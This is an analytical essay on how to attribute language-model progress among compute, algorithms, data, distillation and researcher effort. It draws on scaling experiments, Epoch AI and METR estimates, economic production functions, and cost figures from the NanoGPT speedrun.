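A scale-dependent gain is an extreme case of two causes whose effects multiply. In the worked example, the newer recipe's inventors finished their work before the gain started to grow, and every later increase came when people bought more chips. But those chips lowered the loss faster than they would have under the older recipe, so the inventors contributed to those increases too.

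Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 research note, makes a more useful comparison between the actual gains and those that would have occurred if compute had stopped growing. It uses figures from the November 2025 version of the Gundlach paper. The efficiency gain over an LSTM between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400× with actual compute growth, but would have been only 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to Transformers, so without that one discovery, progress at a fixed budget would have been very slow.

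Cunningham and colleagues capture the extreme version of this in a toy model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is less than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, further improvements do nothing until someone buys more chips. In such a world, even a sudden leap in the quality of research would bring limited benefits on a fixed budget.

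They also offer a different explanation of the history. Researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for such ideas. Economists call this directed technical change. If compute budgets had been frozen, researchers would have had little reason to look for these ideas and no way to confirm that they worked. They might have concentrated on getting more from small training runs, as academic groups with little compute already do to some extent. If so, the gain grows with scale partly because of what researchers chose to look for, and a calculation that holds compute fixed understates what they would have achieved on a fixed budget.

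Forethought argues that more compute makes ideas whose gains grow with scale easier to find, which would reduce the credit due to whoever found them first. A new method has to beat an established one that people have spent years tuning. A slightly wrong learning rate can hide a 1.2× advantage in small experiments, but if the advantage is 1,000× in large ones, even a poor implementation will win. In Forethought's example, a researcher who invented the Transformer in 2026 and implemented it badly might see a 100-fold improvement over LSTMs instead of a 1,000-fold one, and would almost certainly notice it. By this argument, the Transformer would not have stayed undiscovered for long while compute kept growing.

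This argument fits the correction of Kaplan's rule very well. Around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend almost the same model, so even a brilliant researcher confined to runs of that size would have had little reason to prefer one of them. The argument fits the Transformer less well. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale they compared, and most of that advantage remained with the older components. A gain that large is visible on very modest hardware. The experiments drew on several years' experience in tuning Transformers, which nobody had in 2017, but they suggest that finding the idea did not require large amounts of compute, even though compute made it much more valuable.

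Josephson goes further, classing the Transformer as a "compute-dependent" advance, meaning one with little or no benefit at small scale. He guesses that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. He and his colleagues based the classification largely on published accounts and did not test each advance at several sizes. A better example from their study is multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs. It gave no training gain on their small model, and researchers saw little use for it in 2019 because memory was seldom a problem for models of that size, but it became valuable as models grew.

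Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though few runs are now at the frontier. Josephson replies that the experiments considered "small" have grown. An experiment on several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to the training run for GPT-4, but larger than almost anything researchers could do a few years ago. Both may be right, since researchers don't need a full-size run to find a scale-dependent improvement but do need runs large enough for the gain to show. The size required varies by idea, as the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction show.

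Reinforcement learning may be another improvement that depends on scale. A model that almost never succeeds has few good answers to learn from. Anson Ho suspects that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, but says the evidence isn't conclusive. Researchers have measured the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at several compute budgets, but nobody has done this for reinforcement learning.

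If most improvements need large training runs, a government limit on the size of those runs would stay effective for longer than a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies, and governments would have less need to restrict research as well. Forethought doubts that governments could let training runs keep growing and still hold back algorithmic progress, because each increase in compute would reveal ideas whose benefits had been too small to notice before.

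It's less clear what would happen to research if compute stopped growing now. Past progress at a fixed budget was slow, which suggests that future progress would be too. But if each level of compute brings its own set of useful ideas, the number that researchers found at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to how many they could find at 10²⁷. Some recent evidence also suggests that progress doesn't always need larger runs. Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

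## Better data and improvements that efficiency figures miss

The argument about data that Anson Ho finds most convincing comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge objects that forecasters divide progress into compute and a remainder, then attribute the whole remainder to algorithms. He would count data as a separate category, and he thinks it accounts for much of the remainder.

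Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their architectures and training setups are almost identical, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. He thinks a developer with an unlimited supply of Llama 2's kind of text would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages, which only occasionally contain mathematics or code. Qwen3's developers added vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. He suspects Llama 2 would still do better on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

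He also points to spending on Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training examples. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI companies. That money pays for doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and explanations in their own fields. Training data now also includes working copies of websites such as Amazon for AI agents to practise on.

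None of this measures how much data contributed, and Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. Some progress clearly does not come from data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, always on the same text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time by a factor of 31, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

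The effects of data and algorithms can also be hard to tell apart after the fact. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's post on algorithmic progress, compares Gopher with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched them on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, although it was two years older and was trained on too little text for its size. The critic found no obvious algorithm behind the advantage. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books as the other models' did, though he thinks unpublished tricks at Google DeepMind could also explain the result.

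Millidge's argument applies mainly to estimates based on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate used the loss on standard texts, mostly from Wikipedia, and training on mathematics problems does little to lower that loss. For the same reason, better data could have improved useful skills by more than the part of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't account for.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

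Millidge suggested training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, always with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. In September 2026, two researchers published a larger version of this experiment. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

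They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer throughout. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best model size. They couldn't compare losses, because a model trained on one collection has an advantage in predicting more of the same text. They used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found these gains:

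| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular dataset to benefit from a better recipe.

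Multiplying the separate compute gains, 12.0× and 3.7×, gives 44×, three times the joint gain. Effects that add on the benchmark scale correspond to compute gains that multiply only if every combination's score rises at the same rate with the logarithm of compute, which apparently isn't the case here. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair, a developer who already had the 2025 data would have gained only another 1.25× from the 2025 model recipe. Some of the discrepancy could be noise, since the researchers trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

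The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which has 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and the researchers expect that a coding benchmark would have favored very different data. Their estimate for model recipes may also be too low, because they had limited resources to tune each one. METR cites two analyses of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the training text is fixed, that estimate efficiency per FLOP grows 1.6× to 1.7× a year. But contestants tune heavily for one small model and one target, so that rate may be too high for recipes in general use.

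### Does data matter as much in large models?

The largest runs in the experiment used about one fifty-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The researchers give several reasons why data quality might matter less at Grok 4's scale. A small model can store little, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can be trained on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. This shortage matters more now that developers train some models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as Hoffmann's ratio recommends.

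There is some evidence that the choice of data still matters for large models, trained with well over 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The average score on ten tasks was 53.2, 57.0 or 60.1, depending on which of three collections of web text Nvidia used. That 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studies. The three collections are all fairly recent, so the comparison doesn't measure progress since 2019, and a difference in points isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

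The experiment also left out important kinds of data. Most of its datasets are subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers didn't test expert-written or synthetic text.

### When nobody counts the teacher

Stronger models are one source of synthetic training data. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student can learn more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because it is trained on the probability the teacher gives to every possible word, while ordinary text supplies only the word the writer used. For example, when BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, completes "the beginning of a beautiful", it gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", but also some probability to "future", "story" and "world".

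In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model with 66 million parameters from a version of BERT with 110 million. The student scored 77.0 on a set of language tests, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. Its training took about 90 hours on eight V100 processors, or 720 processor-hours.

In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes DistilBERT's training compute as 3% of BERT's and infers a thirty- to forty-fold reduction. But Sanh and colleagues, who developed DistilBERT, don't say how much compute BERT took. They compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT, which needed a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 processor-hours. DistilBERT's 720 hours are 2.9% of that, which may be where the 3% came from. RoBERTa was also stronger than BERT, so the ratio isn't a compute-equivalent gain for DistilBERT.

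Whatever the right figure is, it would leave out the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT learned from BERT's predictions, but Sanh and colleagues also initialized it with a copy of every second layer of BERT. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the score by 3.7 points. DistilBERT therefore started with some of what gradient descent had already found in training BERT.

Suppose a developer would need R units of compute to train a model of a given quality the ordinary way, but only S units with a teacher that took T units to train. The usual calculation gives a gain of R/S. If n students share the cost of the teacher, the gain is

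R / (S + T/n)

With R = 10, S = 1 and T = 30, the apparent gain is 10. When the teacher's compute is included, the gain is only 0.32 for one student and first exceeds 1 with four students. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found the same pattern in actual training runs. In its results, ordinary training was always more efficient when the compute for a student included the teacher's pretraining, but distillation was often more efficient when it didn't.

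Leaving out the teacher's training compute can still make sense, because a company that already has a large model has already used that compute, and anyone with access to the teacher can train a student with little more. But distillation only reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, while a better optimizer can also produce a more capable model with the same compute. In a note to his newsletter, Ho explains that if the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation would let developers match it with less compute, but wouldn't give them a more capable model for another 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying a frontier company's compute by the apparent gain from distillation would therefore overstate what the company can build.

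Distillation can't explain all the fast estimates, since Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. But distilled models are hard to exclude. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, learned partly from an early version of the company's own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

### Falling prices for running a model

Distillation may also explain much of the fall in the price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* tracked the price of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. For a fixed score, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach and three co-authors then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps the price close to the cost. After dividing out hardware improvements, they attributed the remaining fall of about 3× a year to algorithms.

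In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says he thinks distillation is the main cause of that 3×. A commenter objected that distillation should lower prices once, when companies first adopt it, rather than every year. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, while another distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models could have the same scores, but the smaller one would be cheaper to run. Prices can therefore keep falling as long as the models being distilled keep improving.

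The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size. If Byrnes is right, part of the 3× comes from companies using more compute on teachers, so the 3× isn't all algorithmic. *The Price of Progress* offers some indirect support. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and his co-authors suggest distillation as one possible reason, along with mixture-of-experts models, but didn't test either.

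### Who should get credit for better data?

Filtering is research in the ordinary sense, since people propose a way to select text, train a model on the result, and keep the method if the model improves. UltraFineWeb, for example, uses a classifier trained to predict which text would help. Most collections in the 2026 experiment came from the same web archive, so the experiment's 12-fold gain is mostly evidence about filtering. The gain belongs in an estimate of researchers' contribution, even though "algorithmic" is a poor name for it.

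AI researchers deserve only some of the credit for gains from expert-written data. A doctor paid to write medical questions supplies knowledge rather than searching for a better training recipe, though researchers still decide what data to buy and how to use it. The doctor counts as a researcher if the term covers everyone whose work improves the model except the people who make chips.

Whether better synthetic data counts as an algorithmic improvement depends on where the data came from and whether the model's training compute includes the compute used to generate it. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that it does count, citing AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The argument is convincing for AlphaGo Zero, because its training compute included playing those games. It is less convincing when the text comes from a larger model that someone trained earlier.

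Many data improvements combine researchers' ideas with text written by already trained models. *Physics of Language Models* describes experiments in which a model was trained on a fact in the same wording up to 100 times and often still couldn't use it to answer questions. When the fact appeared in varied wordings, the model learned it properly. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had an already trained language model rephrase some of their training text. This worked better than repeating the original, even though the rephrasing added no new facts.

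### Work that makes larger runs possible

Byrnes divides improvements to language models into five categories:

- **Core learning algorithms**, such as architectures and optimizers.
- **Methods that make long contexts practical**, so that a model can use much more text at once.
- **Optimizations** for particular hardware and training setups.
- **Better data**, including distillation.
- **Changes that are hard to express as efficiency**, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning, handling images and using tools.

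Compute-equivalent gain measured on loss suits the core learning algorithms well, but long-context improvements are much harder to measure that way. In principle, the original Transformer could read a text of any length, but its memory demands would soon leave the processors almost idle. Multi-query attention reduced those demands at some cost in quality, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Another method, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones. A critic of Byrnes reports that DeepSeek used it to extend a model's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in only 2,000 training steps. Byrnes considers this category very important but doesn't try to quantify it. The experiment with seven recipes couldn't have detected such improvements, because every model had a context of only 2,048 tokens.

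Efficiency figures also miss optimizations that get more work out of the same chips. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's attention step, sped up some training setups about threefold, but the gain is recorded as extra compute because the chips complete more operations per hour.

Byrnes guesses that such work could make a careless first version of a training program run 20 times faster, and perhaps triple the speed of one that engineers have already improved for months. He argues that these gains can't keep compounding, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. That seems right for a fixed cluster, but developers keep building larger ones. Megatron-LM's developers achieved 30% of peak performance on a single V100 in 2019, and Meta achieved about 40% on 16,000 H100s in 2024. Coordinating that many chips without losing performance took a great deal of engineering,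 even though the efficiency figure hardly changed.

Other work keeps large training runs from failing. Bigger models can become unstable, with gradients that suddenly grow out of control, as Arcee's team found with Trinity Large. Even in the small 2026 experiment, the researchers' version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile. They think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they warn against concluding from their result that this research mattered less than data.

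If a new form of normalization lets a company train with ten times as much compute, recorded training compute rises tenfold, but measured efficiency may not change. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined at the new scale because the old recipe couldn't have used that much compute. An ordinary accounting attributes the improvement entirely to chips, even though researchers made the larger run possible.

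### Training on feedback and reasoning

Training on human feedback can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text, so estimates based on loss miss this gain. On benchmarks, the gain depends on the task. InstructGPT was far better at following instructions but no better on many other tests.

Training models to reason at length is the largest recent change of this kind. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its compute-equivalent gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark scores against training compute for a family of non-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then used the curve to estimate how much training compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score.

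The estimated improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1 was about 9× on GPQA-Diamond. Estimates for the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value around 10×. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they examined used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so the improvement on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the one from the Transformer.

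About half of the gain came from letting the model think longer when it answers. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens as without it. If the total gain is 10× and the halves are equal on a logarithmic scale, training contributed only about 3×. The rest depends on compute used each time the model answers a question, which training estimates don't include.

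Ho and Berg call several parts of their method suspicious. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and they didn't adjust for other improvements in the GPT series. Those improvements make extra compute look more effective than it is, so the true gain could be larger. A very large gain may also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there wouldn't be enough text.

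The benefit also varies widely between tasks. For one version of Claude, it was four times as large on a set of competition mathematics problems as on GPQA-Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and one of the smallest gains was on guessing where a photograph was taken. Performance in mathematics and programming is easier to improve because a computer can check the answers, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal.

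Later data fits this pattern. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress didn't speed up on WeirdML, where models get five attempts at an unusual programming task and no outside tools, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

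Reasoning training also makes it harder to separate data from algorithms. It needs both a collection of checkable problems and a method for learning from them, which someone has to invent. As with recipes and compute, much of the gain comes from combining the two.

### Breaking down a 600-fold saving

Nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2, which Willison (2026) quotes from the project's creator, Andrej Karpathy, shows how many kinds of work can go into a single figure. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of the saving, which he offers only as a guess:

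| Cause | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The hardware figure has the firmest basis, since Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year compounds to about 6× over seven years. Byrnes chose the other figures to show that his account could fit the total. Even so, his factors of 5 and 8 are fairly close to the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0 that the 2026 experiment found seven months later with somewhat less compute. But the joint gain in that experiment was only about 15×, while his two factors multiply to 40. If the two gains overlap as much in nanochat, something else must explain more of the saving.

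*Nanochat*'s own records show how much the data can matter. Three improvements cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours between January and March 2026. Lower-precision arithmetic and a larger batch, along with a change in model size, together saved 0.28 hours. Switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset then saved another 0.74. At the prices on *nanochat*'s project page, the cost fell to $48, almost 900 times less than in 2019.

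Optimizations are harder to measure. The two analyses of the NanoGPT speedrun that METR cites agree on the growth in efficiency per FLOP, which would compound to between 27- and 41-fold over seven years. But Whitfill finds a 707-fold fall in training time on the same hardware since 2019, while Gundlach finds about a 75-fold fall in cost. Although time and cost are different measures, much of the disagreement probably concerns lower-precision arithmetic, FlashAttention and other improvements that a FLOP count doesn't include.

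### Which way the omissions push

These omissions don't all bias the estimate of researchers' contribution in the same direction:

| Omission | What gets the credit | Estimate of researchers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The compute used to train a teacher | The student's recipe | Too high |
| Extra compute used while answering | Reasoning training | Too high |
| Knowledge bought from outside experts | The recipe | Too high, if only AI researchers count |
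| Work on stability and faster code | Training compute | Too low |
| Longer contexts | Usually nothing | Too low |
| Training on human feedback | Nothing, if the measure is loss | Too low |

The table omits data filtering because including it would not change the total. It would shift some credit from the people who design architectures to the people who choose training text, which matters when estimating the contribution of algorithms but not that of researchers as a whole.

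The direction of the error depends on the estimate. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure is probably too low as a measure of what researchers contributed, because the study used loss and covered models published by 2023, before reasoning training and when distillation was less common among leading models. Scher's estimates of catching up and the fall in inference prices are more likely to be too high, because a developer who follows the frontier can benefit from a teacher model's compute without paying for it. Estimates for the newest frontier models could be off in either direction, because developers have published very little about how much of their training data came from other models.

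## How researchers, experiments and AI systems produce better recipes

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain economic growth. An economy produces more when it has more workers and machines, but output usually grows faster than those additions can explain. Suppose output grows 3% a year while capital grows 3% and labor grows 1%. If capital earns a third of national income and labor earns the rest, the two inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth. Economists call the other 1.3 points the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. It includes better schooling, better management and errors in counting machines or hours of work, as well as the technological progress that many people use it to measure.

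Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by assuming that capability C equals efficiency A times training compute T, measuring C and T, and calculating A as C/T. A therefore includes anything that makes a model better without adding operations to its own training run. That covers researchers' ideas, but also expert-written data, text from earlier models, and the chips on which researchers run experiments.

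Efficiency gains can still depend on compute, because T includes only the compute for the run that produced the model. A company might use chips to train hundreds of test models to find a better recipe, and any resulting gain would count as efficiency.

### A production function for research

Working out how much of A comes from people requires a model of how research effort turns into efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

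Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the increase in efficiency per year, L is the number of researchers, and A is the efficiency they have already achieved. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ determines how much a larger staff helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is 0.5, the rate rises by only 41%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the same staff achieves the same percentage gain every year. If it is 1, their annual percentage gain is half as large once recipes are twice as efficient.

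When β is above zero, efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort grows too:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

This seems to be normal, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take the estimate that efficiency triples every year and assume, based on figures for staff and chips, that research effort has also tripled every year. Together, these rates make λ/β about 1. They also mean the percentage gain from each unit of effort has fallen by two thirds a year, so a steady rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show that each researcher contributes as much as before.

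Their fuller model replaces L with total research effort R, which combines researchers, experiment compute and AI agents:

growth of R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Each g is the growth rate of an input and each S is its share of research spending. L stands for researchers, E for experiment compute and K for the compute that runs AI agents. The formula uses spending shares because a company with a well-planned budget gets as much progress from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of chips. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%.

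One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose people also account for a third of research spending, experiment compute accounts for the rest, and both grow at the same rate. People would then supply a third of the growth in research effort. If better recipes account for 44% of AI progress in log terms, people would contribute about 15 percentage points of that and experiment compute about 29.

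This example shows how large the correction could be, but the true shares are unknown. It also describes only small changes in each input, not the removal of all researchers, which would stop progress.

### How much compute new ideas take

The compute used to develop individual ideas varies greatly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the hardware's capacity in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

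| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23 TFLOP/s |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 TFLOP/s |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 TFLOP/s |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 TFLOP/s |
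| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 TFLOP/s |

The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips. All the experiments in their paper took about one twelve-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. This fits the evidence from small models that finding the idea took little compute.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations. Many of these do the same mathematics faster, so nobody has to train a model to check that the result is as good. Some still need a lot of hardware, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips has to be tested on that many.

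The compute used in experiments for the other innovations grew about 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, more than Chinchilla's training run took.

Barnett also asked what would have happened if governments had limited researchers' compute. Half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That may be too strong, because he counts innovations without weighting them by how much they helped. If a few scale-dependent innovations account for most of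 the progress, losing half of the innovations could eliminate far more than half of the progress.

His figures also cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work each paper built on, and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in larger models. Researchers therefore used more compute than his figures show. But with less compute available, they would probably have been more careful with it, so an idea may have required less than the published amount.

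### Most research compute goes to experiments

Company budgets include the cost of failed experiments, which published papers leave out. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024 from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on what it called training compute. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute in 2024 and $5 billion for total research and development compute.

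The final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million, or 10% of that. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of roughly $390 million.

Two Chinese companies show a pattern similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

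These are shares of spending, and experiments' share of actual computing operations is probably somewhat smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job. Denain and Wu also expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

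Efficiency estimates can be distorted if they count only the compute used in final training runs. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so such an estimate would attribute all of GPT-5's advantage to a better recipe. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

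### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company with more or better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they would choose them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this substitution can go. They combine experiment compute E and labor L into research effort with a standard economic formula:

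F = (γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Suppose γ is one half and there is initially one unit of each input. If labor then increases 100-fold while compute stays the same, research effort rises about 30-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labor would double it. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

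Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the hiring and compute choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to salaries, a company that minimizes its costs should increase its compute per employee by σ%. Compute got much cheaper over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are good substitutes.

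They then tried a version that assumes the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, since a test at nearly full size needs more compute as frontier models grow. The estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

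The two answers differ because the price of a single operation fell relative to salaries, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The data can't show which price matters. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and most had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

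The first estimate is also uncertain, because adding training compute to the analysis changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate were right. But this check is weak, because the data's figures for research compute are training compute divided by three. Nobody yet knows how much of the research behind better recipes would still have happened with much less hardware.

### The price of a 1% speedup

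The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. It is one of the few cases where outsiders can observe both the effort spent on improvements and the resulting gains. In July 2026, METR estimated how much work the speedrun's records took.

Two prolific contributors told METR they remembered spending about 140 hours on six of their records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates for those six records were too low, so METR scaled all its estimates up by 58%. This gave about 16 hours per 1% for the more recent records. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

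If every 1% reduction in training time cost the same, a tenfold speedup would take about 230 reductions (0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.1) and cost about $570,000. One person could do it in a little under two years of full-time work.

This is only an illustration. METR found that the cost of each 1% improvement stayed stable while the record fell from about three minutes to one and a half, only a twofold speedup. In Jones's formula, a constant cost means that β is close to zero, and METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

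The cost also depends heavily on where the ideas come from. METR estimates that all the records up to April 2026, which together made training more than 30 times faster, took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000. That is less than half the price of the hypothetical tenfold speedup. The early records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants mostly adapted techniques others had already published. Across the contest, an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one. The $250,000 excludes the work of the people who first developed the copied techniques and most of the time that unsuccessful contestants spent.

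These figures also don't carry over to frontier companies. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. Ideas can be the bottleneck when a full training run takes less than two minutes. The speedrun also measures time instead of operations, so its gains aren't strictly compute-equivalent gains.

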